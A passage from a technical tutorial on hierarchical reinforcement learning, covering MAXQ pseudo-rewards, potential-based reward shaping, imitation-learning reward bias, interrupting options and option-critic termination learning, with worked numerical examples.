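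Raising the penalty solves both problems, and without discounting there is no point at which it stops the subtask from ending. Wandering forever at −1 per step costs more than any finite penalty. With discounting, wandering forever has a finite cost. If each step gives a reward $r$ and the subtask ends after $k$ steps with a final reward $K$, its total is

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k K \;=\; \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^k\left(K - \frac{r}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

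The first term on the right, $r/(1-\gamma)$, is the value of never ending the subtask. If $K$ is higher than that, the bracket is positive, so the agent does best to end soon. If $K$ is lower, the bracket is negative, so the agent does best to make $k$ as large as it can.

With $r = -1$ per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, never ending the subtask gives a return of −100. Suppose something blocks the way to the goal, and the only remaining ending is a side exit with a penalty of 120. Leaving after one step gives −119.8, and leaving after a hundred steps gives about −107.3. Both are worse than staying forever, so the optimal policy never ends the subtask.

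The parent can't learn from this, because it updates its estimates only when a call returns. Early in training, random exploration sometimes takes the agent out by the side exit, but that becomes rarer as the agent settles on the actions that look best.

With this discount factor, then, the penalty has to be under 100 for the subtask to end when the goal is out of reach. It also has to be large enough to make the goal the better ending when the agent can get there, which by the same formula requires

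$$P > 100\,(1 - 0.99^{\,n-m}).$$

For $m = 2$ and $n = 15$, the lower limit is about 12.2, and a penalty of 50 gets both situations right. Dietterich's penalty of 100 would be exactly at the upper limit. With $\gamma = 0.95$, never ending has a value of −20, so a penalty of 100 would be far too large. In a task with no cost per step, any penalty keeps the agent inside when no better ending is available.

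Large penalties cause other problems too. Suppose each step along a narrow passage carries a 10% risk of slipping through a side exit. A penalty of 100 lowers the expected return by about 10 for each step there, so the agent will accept a detour of roughly ten steps to avoid one. With a penalty of 10,000, it will accept a detour of about a thousand steps, even if recovering from a slip would take only two moves. Very low values can also disrupt exploration. In the corridor maze, Dietterich had trouble with a method that chooses actions according to their estimated values, because a single very bad trial could lower an action's value so far that the agent never tried it again.

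### Rewards along the way

An agent that receives pseudo-rewards only at the end of a subtask has no guidance until it first reaches an ending by chance, so designers often add rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards can make the agent avoid finishing, as the formula above shows with another set of invented numbers. Suppose each step earns a bonus of 0.1 and completion earns 5, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no other rewards. Never finishing is worth $0.1/0.01 = 10$. Finishing after $k$ steps is worth $10 - 5 \times 0.99^k$, which is always less than 10 and rises the longer the agent waits. The completion reward would have to be more than 10 to make finishing worthwhile. Without discounting, no finite reward would be enough for an agent that can put off finishing indefinitely.

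A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly can cause this even if it doesn't come at every step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer player that gets a reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it, move away and touch it again, without trying to win the game.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near its starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

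### Bonuses that cancel out

If riding away had cost as much as riding back earned, a full circle would have brought no profit. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then brings an extra reward of

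$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem states that adding $F$ to the task reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any potential. The condition on how runs end comes from the proof.

For a run through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right].$$

Written out, it begins $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1) + \dots$. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, with the same power of $\gamma$. The sum therefore "telescopes", and only its two ends remain:

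$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because it is already in $s_0$ when it makes its first choice. That leaves $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that this term vanishes for a run that goes on forever if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. For a run that ends, it vanishes if the potential of the final state is zero. In both cases, shaping changes the total for every run from $s_0$ by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's average total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best.

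Ng and his co-authors also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, only rescaling the rewards or adding a term based on a potential is guaranteed not to make the agent learn a worse policy.

The bonus of 0.1 per step looks like an exception because it can be written as a potential-based reward. A potential of −10 in every state gives $0.99 \times (-10) + 10 = 0.1$ at each step. The bonus is harmless in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of zero, so the last step must give $0 + 10 = 10$ instead of 0.1. With that final reward, the discounted bonuses add up to 10 no matter when or whether the agent finishes, so even a small additional reward for finishing makes it the better choice.

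*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one to subtract the final state's potential, so that potential must be zero.

### Unequal potentials at the endings

A potential that someone designs for the whole state space, for instance from the distance to a goal, will usually not be zero where runs end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how far this can mislead the agent. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another leads to an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second ending is clearly better by task reward. With shaping, however, the first scores $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent picks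 the wrong one whenever

$$1000\gamma > 100 + 10\gamma, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma > \tfrac{10}{99} \approx 0.10.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the scores are 990 and about 110.

In earlier work Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition. He now points out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which can differ between routes. The potential of the final state has to be zero, so that the last transition adds $-\Phi$ of the state before it and cancels the potential built up on the way.

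The rule applies to any state where a run stops, including one where a time limit cuts the run short. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue through it. Grześ adds that Ng and his co-authors did not specify the potential of goal states. They ruled out shaping rewards only for actions taken in a goal state, so a non-zero potential there still affects the reward for reaching it.

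When a subtask ends in $s_N$ after $N$ steps, a MAXQ pseudo-reward adds $\gamma^N\tilde{R}(s_N)$ to the subtask's total reward, and potential-based shaping adds a leftover term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$. These terms have the same form, so someone who shapes a subtask and forgets to set the potential to zero where it ends has accidentally added pseudo-rewards.

Proper shaping therefore can't repair a bad pseudo-reward or goal condition either. In the two-room maze with the faulty definition, a potential that rises towards the goal and is zero at all three endings would still leave the scores from the upper door one apart, and the trained robot would still go back out. Shaping can help the robot learn a subtask's best ending sooner, but which ending is best still depends on the task reward and the pseudo-rewards.

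Setting the potential to zero at every ending can produce rewards that look odd. *Reward Machines* (2020) computes potentials automatically from a small state machine that tracks progress through the task. In its example, an agent must deliver coffee, and breaking a decoration ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee. The paper calls this unfortunate, but the theorem doesn't permit different potentials for good and bad endings.

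Breakage is still a poor choice despite its positive reward. Before it has the coffee, the agent also gets 0.09 for each step in which it makes no progress, and the discounted total for doing that forever is $0.09/(1-0.9) = 0.9$ as well. The shaping rewards for a successful delivery have the same total, and the delivery also earns the task reward. But an agent that has never completed a delivery has no experience of that extra reward, only of the 0.9 it gets at once for breaking things. To make breakage worse than waiting, the designer has to add a penalty to the task reward or a pseudo-reward.

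Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes to speed up learning. Suppose the only task reward is at the goal and a time limit cuts most episodes off before the agent gets there. With zero final potentials, the telescoping sum gives every failed episode from the same start the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, whether the agent almost reached the goal or went the wrong way. With a non-zero final potential, the near miss scores higher, but the agent may learn to stop near the goal.

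For potentials learned during training, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives zero potential at terminal states as the standard condition. It warns that learning won't necessarily produce this, so the designer has to impose it.

### Staying alive and ending early

A reward can favour long or short runs without anyone intending it, because it always has the same sign. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations instead of a given reward. The paper examines generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the expert took action $a$ in state $s$. The agent earns more reward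 when its actions look more like the expert's.

One common formula for the reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is always positive. Another is $\log D$, which is always negative. The reward after an episode ends is implicitly zero, so $K = 0$ in the earlier formula. A constant positive $r$ therefore makes it best never to end the episode, and a constant negative $r$ makes it best to end at once. Real discriminators don't give constant rewards, but positive rewards still favor longer episodes and negative rewards shorter ones.

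Their example has three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues assume a fully trained discriminator, which gives a reward of about zero for the step back, since the expert never takes it. For the step from 1 to 2, $D = 1/2$ and the reward is $-\log(1/2) \approx 0.69$. For the step to the goal, $D = 2/3$ and the reward is about 1.10. (The paper prints 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same quantities in base-10 logarithms.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, the totals are

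$$\text{expert: } 0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{with the loop: } 0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44.$$

The loop scores higher than the expert's route even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as non-expert behavior. For the expert's route to score higher, the first step's reward would have to be less than about 2% of the last step's, but here it is 63%. Alternatively, with these rewards, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.73, which would make the agent give very little weight to distant rewards on any longer task.

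To test the effect of the reward's sign alone, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step. They trained the agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that scores higher the longer it stays upright. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached episode rewards of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. A good result for an imitation method on this kind of task may therefore be due in large part to the sign of its reward.

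The positive reward hurt performance on tasks where speed matters. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm with three blocks on a table. One task was to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and a second was to push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the positive reward, $-\log(1-D)$, and no special treatment of endings, the agent failed completely to imitate the demonstrations.

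The problem remains even when the reward can take either sign. A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Early in training, the agent's behaviour is easy to tell from the expert's, so most of its rewards are negative. The agent often learns to end the episode early to avoid more negative rewards, before it has learned to imitate the expert.

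Their solution was to learn the value of an ending instead of setting it to zero. After the last step, the agent enters an artificial "absorbing" state that it can never leave, and the discriminator learns a reward $r_a$ for being there by comparing how expert runs and agent runs end. An ending is then worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted sum of receiving $r_a$ at every step from then on. The agent compares this with receiving $r$ at every step if it carries on, so neither choice has an automatic advantage. In effect, the demonstrations supply the pseudo-reward. They also tried adding the whole sum to the reward at the final step, but in practice this was much less stable than letting the agent learn the value step by step.

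With this change, their algorithm quickly learned both robot-arm tasks from the same demonstrations. This comparison may not isolate the effect of how endings are treated, because the published algorithm also uses the reward that can take either sign. In a cleaner comparison, they ran an AIRL discriminator with and without learned rewards for the absorbing state. They concluded that a reward that can take either sign also needs proper handling of endings to prevent the agent from stopping early.

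Kostrikov and colleagues represent the absorbing state by setting one special input to one and all others to zero, so it looks the same after a success as after a failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can hinder learning in tasks where only some endings count as completion. The discriminator can still evaluate the last action before the end, but everything after it earns the same reward, whether the agent finished the task or knocked a block off the table. Distinguishing those endings requires something like Dietterich's goal condition.

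## Interrupting a subtask before it ends

A subtask with the right goal condition can still waste time, because the situation may change while the subtask is running. Dietterich built the "fickle taxi", a version of the taxi task, to show this. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and driven one square away, the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3.

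By then, Put has already called Navigate with the old destination as its target. Put can't call Navigate again with the new destination until Navigate has reached the old one and returned. If the old destination is six moves away, the new one is two moves away, and the destinations are seven moves apart, the taxi takes 13 moves instead of 2, ignoring slips. More training doesn't help, because every policy that runs its subtasks to the end reacts too late.

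### Choosing again after every action

Dietterich's remedy is to learn with the hierarchy but stop committing to its subtasks. In hierarchical greedy execution, control returns to the root after every single action. The agent then searches all paths from the root down to a single action and executes the action at the end of the best one. For a taxi with the passenger on board, the score of one such path is

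$$V(\text{North},s) + C(\text{Navigate}(t),s,\text{North}) + C(\text{Put},s,\text{Navigate}(t)) + C(\text{Root},s,\text{Put}).$$

When the destination changes, $t$ changes with it in the next search, and the taxi turns round at once.

Dietterich states a guarantee for this procedure:

$$V^\pi(s) \le V^{hg}(s) \le V^{hg*}(s).$$

$V^\pi$ is the value of the learned policy without interruption, $V^{hg}$ is the score of the best path, and $V^{hg*}$ is what the agent earns by greedy execution. $V^\pi \le V^{hg}$ holds because the path that $\pi$ would take is one of those searched. The argument for $V^{hg} \le V^{hg*}$ is that $V^{hg}$ is calculated as if the agent returned to $\pi$ after one greedy choice, whereas the agent chooses again at every step.

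The published proof is a sketch, and it seems to need a condition that it doesn't state. $C(\text{Root},s,\text{Exit})$ is the expected reward after Exit has run under its old policy. If a greedy choice inside Exit leads to a different door, that value no longer applies. The two-door maze gives a counterexample, which is calculated here from Dietterich's definitions and is not his own. The robot is five moves from the upper square and three from the lower, and the pseudo-rewards are 0 for the upper door and −3 for the lower. Exit goes to the upper door, because its total of −5 is higher than the lower door's −6, and the robot reaches the goal in seven moves. But after one step towards the lower door, Exit would continue to that door.

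A greedy search by task reward alone therefore gives −3 for leaving by the lower door and −5 for the upper. It adds the root's −2 to both, although that value is right only for the upper door, and the walk from the lower door takes six moves. The robot therefore leaves by the lower door and takes nine moves in total. In this example, the error disappears if Exit keeps choosing by $\tilde{C}$, which includes pseudo-rewards, and only the root reconsiders. The error can't arise in the taxi task, where the route doesn't affect where a subtask ends.

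Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, find a related limit when each subtask keeps its own policy and the agent returns to the top level at every step. They prove that if a high-level policy is optimal for some other schedule of interruptions, with everything below it fixed, then the best way to run it is to choose again at every step. The proof requires that the hierarchy have only two levels of choice or that the top level can directly call anything a lower subtask can call. They also construct a deeper hierarchy in which choosing again from the top lowers the return, because lower subtasks pursue their own rewards.

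Even where the guarantee holds, greedy execution may not improve the policy, because the hierarchy may contain no better path. An agent that knows the transition probabilities could instead look one action ahead and judge the result by the learned values. This lookahead is certain to improve any policy that isn't already optimal, but the agent reconsiders only single actions. Dietterich expects greedy execution to work better in general, because it can switch subtasks near the root of the hierarchy.

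### The interruption theorem

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) prove a similar result for options, in which the options' own policies stay fixed. Let $\mu$ be a high-level policy that chooses among options. $Q^\mu(s,o)$ is the value of continuing option $o$ from state $s$ until it ends and following $\mu$ afterwards. $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of dropping $o$ and letting $\mu$ choose afresh. The agent may interrupt $o$ whenever

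$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s).$$

The resulting policy, $\mu'$, makes the same choices as $\mu$, but its options can end sooner. By the theorem, $V^{\mu'}(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$ in every state, and the inequality is strict wherever the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption. The agent doesn't have to use every opportunity to interrupt, so it doesn't need to know $Q^\mu$ everywhere.

The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and then follows $\mu$ without interruptions. If the interruption condition is never met, nothing changes. If the agent interrupts the option in $s'$ after $k$ steps, the rewards up to that point are the same, and the rest is worth $\gamma^k V^\mu(s')$ instead of the smaller $\gamma^k Q^\mu(s',o)$. So one interruptible option followed by $\mu$ is at least as good as $\mu$ alone. The same argument applies to the second option, the third and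 so on, and in the limit the agent follows $\mu'$ throughout.

The main example is navigation on a continuous plane, in steps of length 0.01. Seven landmarks each have a controller that heads straight for the landmark from anywhere within a certain distance, and one landmark is at the goal. The best route that runs every controller to its end takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts the corners and takes 474. The shortest possible route takes 425, so interruption removes 72% of the excess. This requires no new planning, because the agent compares values it already needed to choose among the landmarks.

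The gain can be larger when finishing a subtask means slowing down. In a second example, Sutton and colleagues move a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings it to rest at 1, and the other takes it to 2 from any position beyond 0.5. Without interruption, the mass nearly stops at 1 and has to accelerate again, so the trip takes over 200 steps, compared with 121 with interruption.

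Unlike these two worlds, the one McGovern, Precup and colleagues describe in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs* changes by itself. A reconnaissance plane has to photograph sites and return before its fuel runs out, while the sky over each site switches at random between clear and cloudy. The options are "fly to this site" for each site and for the base. In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues (1998) report that using these options reduces the problem from 24 billion state-action pairs to fewer than a million pairs of states and controllers.

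McGovern and colleagues compared three planes. The first flew to each site it had chosen, even if the weather changed on the way. The second followed the same policy with interruptions. The third computed the best tour on the assumption that the weather would stay as it was, and recomputed it whenever the weather changed. The plane with interruptions did best. The third plane did worst. It reacted to every change but, unlike the first, did not allow for future changes when choosing where to go.

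The theorem is about discounted rewards. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (Wan, Naik and Sutton, 2021) extends interruption to tasks where the agent maximises its average reward per step.

### Why interruption has to wait

Despite the benefits of choosing again at every step, Dietterich gives two reasons why the agent shouldn't do it from the start of training. The first is that a parent subtask's estimates are updated only when a child returns, so if the agent keeps interrupting Navigate halfway, it never learns where a call to Navigate from Put leads or how long it takes.

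The other reason is that greedy execution relies on values in states that uninterrupted training hardly covers. Put always starts where the passenger got in, so early in training the agent tries Putdown there, fails, and then calls Navigate, which runs until it reaches the destination. MAXQ-Q updates the value of calling Navigate in every state along the way, so it learns that value almost everywhere, but it learns the value of Putdown only at the four marked squares. A greedy agent compares the two values on every square, and Dietterich warns that suddenly switching to greedy execution after training gives quite bad results.

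His solution is to introduce interruption gradually. The agent may take up to $L$ single actions before control returns to the root, and $L$ shrinks over time. In the fickle taxi task, $L$ started at 500, which effectively meant no interruption, and fell by 10 with each trial until it reached 1 after 50 trials. In general, he times the schedule so that $L$ reaches 1 just as exploration dies out, so the agent can try actions in the unfamiliar states while it is still exploring.

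Performance dropped as execution became greedier and the agent met those states, but it soon recovered. The agent then matched the best strictly hierarchical policy sooner than the version without interruption did, and later performed optimally. So interruption did not hurt exploration overall.

In a second task, a 10-by-10 maze with 12 landmarks and a random goal, reducing $L$ from 3,000 to 1 over about 1,500 trials saved about one move per trip. Flat Q-learning eventually found routes about one move shorter still, because even greedy execution can't fully correct values learned from trips that pass through the landmarks.

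Learning only from finished runs is a limitation more of the algorithm than of interruption itself. If an option's policy depends only on the current state, each step inside it also provides evidence about the option. McGovern and colleagues found that methods using this evidence learned option values much faster than methods that wait for the option to end.

Liu and Jing (2026) raise a more recent objection, about exploration, in *When Do Options Help?* They analyse a rule under which an option continues only while its estimated value is higher than the value of choosing again. If the same estimates are used for both the choice and the test, no option can be worth more than the best available choice, so the rule ends every option after one step.

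If the test doesn't account for the high-level policy's exploration, it can keep a promising-looking option running when that policy would have tried another. Liu and Jing construct a case in which the resulting loss grows linearly with the number of steps $T$. It is at least $(T-2)/64$, while an agent that always chooses again loses at most about $64 \ln T + 2$. After a million steps, that is over 15,600 against under 900. This is a worst case, and they also give one where the rule does better than always choosing again. The interruption theorem still holds, but it assumes correct values and a fixed policy, and an agent in training has neither.

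### How often to check, and when to switch

Greedy execution searches the whole hierarchy after every action, which Dietterich calls polling. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling had found a method for the landmark maze that takes less computation. It divides the maze into regions around the landmarks and picks a new landmark as soon as the agent crosses into another region, so the agent usually doesn't reach the landmark it is heading for. This only works where distances between states are defined. Dietterich left it to future research to find interruption conditions for other tasks that take little computation to check.

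The agent can also check less often whether to switch options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes checking every $k$ steps as a way to adjust between choosing again at every step and following each option until it ends. When $k$ is above 1, the state has to include a counter for the steps left until the next check, because the value of an option depends on how soon the agent can leave it.

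Other researchers have tried to learn the switching rule. In 2010, Gheorghe Comanici and Doina Precup gave each policy in a ready-made set an adjustable rule for when to hand over control. Their algorithms tuned these rules to increase the long-term return. This method needs no model of the environment, but it requires a lot of experience.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Interrupt*, did something similar with hand-written routines for walking to the hallways of the four-room grid. Before any training, their agent took about 63 steps to reach the goal, while a version that always finished its routines took 23, presumably because untrained ending rules stop good routines at random. After 1,000 rounds of training, the two were almost equal, at 10.0 and 10.9 steps. The best policy in that grid never interrupts a routine, so they added a test in which one hallway is blocked for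 up to 20 steps. The agent that could interrupt had shorter episodes in this test from about the 200th episode.

With learned values, a rule that switches at the slightest apparent advantage would often switch because of estimation errors. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, therefore switch only when the difference is large. Their high-level policy chooses a target and a time in which to reach it. At every step it also makes a new proposal, using the same random numbers as for the current target, so that any difference comes from the change in the state and not from exploration noise. They tried two tests:

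- The value test switches if the proposal's estimated value exceeds that of the current target by more than a set fraction of the usual variation in such values. They used half a standard deviation.
- The geometric test switches if the two targets call for clearly different movements, judged by direction and speed. It needs no value estimates.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues also had to change the discounting to use actual time steps, as in the SMDP equation with $\gamma^N$. Many hierarchical methods discount once per high-level action, however long it lasts. An agent that controls how long its actions last can then reduce the weight of a future disaster by choosing shorter actions. With a discount factor of 0.97, a disaster 100 time steps away keeps 94% of its weight if the agent takes two actions to reach it, and 54% if it takes twenty.

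In four of seven simulated tasks, their agents beat the method they extend, which does not drop a target early. The advantage was clearest in the two tasks with random events. In one, a ship has to pass a drawbridge that starts to open at step 400, 500 or 600 and is open wide enough 63 steps later. Many interruptions came in the first 100 steps after the bridge started to move. In the other, moving platforms sometimes freeze. Interruptions there were more spread out, probably because a frozen platform doesn't always make the current target a bad one.

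### Training for interruption

All these methods improve how the agent carries out a policy. A policy trained on the assumption that subtasks run to the end may still avoid a subtask that would be an excellent choice if the agent could leave it early. In the October 2026 paper on semi-Markov suboptimality, Liu and Jing separate the two losses. In one of their grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1, and the expected returns are:

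| High-level policy trained for | Subtasks run to their end | New choice at every step |
|---|---|---|
| subtasks that run to their end | −12 | −11 |
| a new choice at every step | −14 | −8 |

Interrupting the old policy saves one step, and retraining it for interruption saves three more. The retrained policy is the worst of all if the agent then has to finish every subtask. These results come from one small grid, but they suggest that adding interruption only after training can miss most of the possible gain.

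Liu and Jing recommend that the agent still collect its experience in uninterrupted runs, because these take it to places that it would rarely reach by changing its mind at every step. It can learn from those runs as if it were free to switch. After each single step of subtask $\omega$ from $s$ to $s'$, it moves the high-level value of $\omega$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{\omega'} V^{hi}(s',\omega').$$

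The maximum includes every subtask the agent could switch to, even though the agent doesn't switch while collecting data. The update needs only one step, not a finished run, so it avoids Dietterich's first difficulty. The reported gains come from both the new training target and interruption after training.

Many current methods still don't interrupt subtasks. *S3* (2026) picks a new subgoal at fixed intervals. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) holds the agent to its subgoal until it arrives or fails. The method records where failures happen to help the high-level policy identify unreliable subgoals, and it reduces the number of decisions that policy has to make. Giving up interruption for these benefits seems reasonable when the main problem is unreachable subgoals, but not when the environment changes before the agent reaches its subgoal.

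Interrupting a subtask can also incur a penalty. *Engagement Process* (2026) tests this with a patrol that must work through checkpoints and answer alarms, where each phase of the work at a checkpoint takes time and carries a penalty if interrupted. A controller that could switch only between phases avoided these penalties but missed urgent alarms. One that could interrupt during a phase resolved more alarms and had a higher return. The interruption theorem still applies with such penalties as long as $V^\mu(s)$ includes them.

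*Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language-model agents that run machine-learning experiments. It considers two agents that take turns, each starting its turn with the work so far but an empty context. Citing the interruption theorem, it shows that cutting a session short does no harm if a fresh start is worth at least as much as continuing.

Like the fickle passenger, a user may revise a request while an agent is carrying it out on a website. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) inserted such changes after 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the usual number of steps. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded most often when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse earlier work. Smaller models did best with early changes and got worse as half-finished work accumulated. Unlike the taxi, which has nothing to undo when it turns round, a web agent may have to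 correct forms it has already filled in.

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to return to the interrupted subtask. The agent drops the subtask and, if it chooses that subtask again later, starts from whatever state it is in by then. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that a collection of options doesn't by itself show that an agent can keep several plans going, interrupt them and resume them.

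## Learning subgoals and endings along with the high-level policy

In the methods described so far, a person decides what the subtasks are, even if the agent learns how to carry them out or when to leave them. That person must understand the task well, and even then a plausible goal condition can make the agent go back and forth through a doorway forever. Since about 2016, researchers have tried to use neural networks to do this work instead. Some systems learn when each option should end. Others end each subtask after a fixed number of steps and learn which state the low-level policy should aim for.

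### Training the ending on the task reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, train the options and the high-level policy together on the task reward alone. The designer chooses only the number of options. Each option $o$ has a policy and a termination function $\beta_o(s)$, the probability that it ends on arriving in $s$. Both depend smoothly on adjustable parameters, so the learner can work out how a small change in each parameter affects the expected return and adjust the parameter to increase it.

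For the endings, the calculation starts with the value of arriving in state $s'$ while option $o$ is running:

$$U(o,s') = (1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

$Q(s',o)$ is the value of continuing with $o$, and $V(s')$ is the value of letting the high-level policy choose again. Suppose continuing is worth 8 and choosing again is worth 10. If the probability of ending is $\beta = 0.2$, the average is 8.4, and with $\beta = 0.3$ it is 8.6, so a higher probability is better here. If continuing were worth more than choosing again, a lower probability would be better.

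Adding up this effect over all the states the agent passes through gives the termination gradient. For termination parameters $\vartheta$ and expected return $J$, it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o}\mu(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,A(s',o), \qquad A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s').$$

The weight $\mu(s',o)$ reflects how often, and how soon, the agent arrives in $s'$ while running $o$. $A$ is the advantage of continuing the current option over choosing again. When $A$ is negative, the minus sign makes the update raise $\beta$, so the option becomes more likely to end in states where another looks better. Bacon and colleagues note that this is a gradual form of Sutton, Precup and Singh's interruption rule.

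The policies inside the options also learn from the return of the whole task, including rewards received after an option ends. So unlike MAXQ subtasks, they need no pseudo-rewards, although a designer can add them.

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in the four-room grid, with the goal in the east doorway for the first 1,000 episodes and then at a random place in the lower right room. Across 350 runs, it learned the first task about as fast as methods without options and recovered faster after the goal moved. With four or eight options, the options were more likely to end near doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways were useful. They also trained eight options on each of four Atari games, and in three of them the agent beat DQN, a well-known method without a hierarchy.

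### Options that last one step

Without a correction, these options get shorter and shorter during training. If the high-level policy always picks the best option, $V(s')$ is the highest of the options' values, so $A$ can't be positive. The update then raises $\beta$ wherever the current option isn't the best one and does nothing where it is. Errors in the value estimates are enough to shorten the options. If two options are equally good, random error makes the current one look worse about half the time. Each time, the update raises its probability of ending, and no later update lowers it.

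If the high-level policy sometimes explores, the pressure to shorten options is slightly weaker, because $V$ is then an average over options and the best option has a positive advantage. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the gradient as lengthening an option that is worth more than a fresh choice. The paper applies options to mixture-of-experts models, neural networks that use only some of their parts for each input.

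Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink to single steps, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. One-step options don't reduce the return, but they make the high-level policy choose at every step, which the hierarchy was supposed to avoid. For the Atari games, they added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option that was nearly the best would continue.

Option-critic can also fail in the opposite way, by learning a single option that runs for the whole episode. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) observe in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that such methods often learn either this or an option that ends at every step. Maximizing the return can also lead to a single option because every option trains on the whole task, so one of them can learn to do all of it, and the task reward gives the agent no reason to keep the others different.

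### Charging for each switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, argue that the return leaves out the main benefit of options, which is that the agent doesn't have to think about what to do next at every step. They therefore charge a deliberation cost $\eta$ each time an option ends. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each step, the average cost per step is

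$$(1-\gamma\kappa)\,\eta.$$

An option that always ends after one step incurs a penalty of $\eta$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.9$, the penalty falls to about $0.11\eta$.

The cost changes $A$ to $A + \eta$ in the termination gradient, so the update makes an ending more likely only if choosing again is better than continuing by more than $\eta$. The 0.01 that Bacon and colleagues added is the special case $\eta = 0.01$.

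Harb and colleagues tried the idea on four Atari games. Without the cost, the probability of ending rose quickly to 100%. With it, options in the maze game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent has to choose a direction. These are the final scores when the cost affected only the termination update:

| Deliberation cost $\eta$ | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
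|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A cost of 0.02 was best in all four games, but the scores have no error ranges. The agent was built on A3C, a method without options. A3C's published scores are higher in every game except Amidar, though its tests used different starting positions.

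They also tried including all future switching costs in the value estimates. This better reflects the idea that thinking takes effort, but the results were erratic. In Asterix the score was 700 with a cost of 0.01 and 8,700 with 0.025, and in Hero it was zero with a cost of 0.005. The simpler version keeps the cost out of the value estimates, much as MAXQ keeps pseudo-rewards out of the parent's estimates.

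The right penalty for switching options depends on the size of the rewards, since a penalty of 0.02 matters little in a game where options differ in value by hundreds of points. If the penalty is too high, the agent never benefits from switching and runs one option throughout. The designer no longer has to write goal conditions but has to find a suitable penalty for each task.

### Making endings predictable

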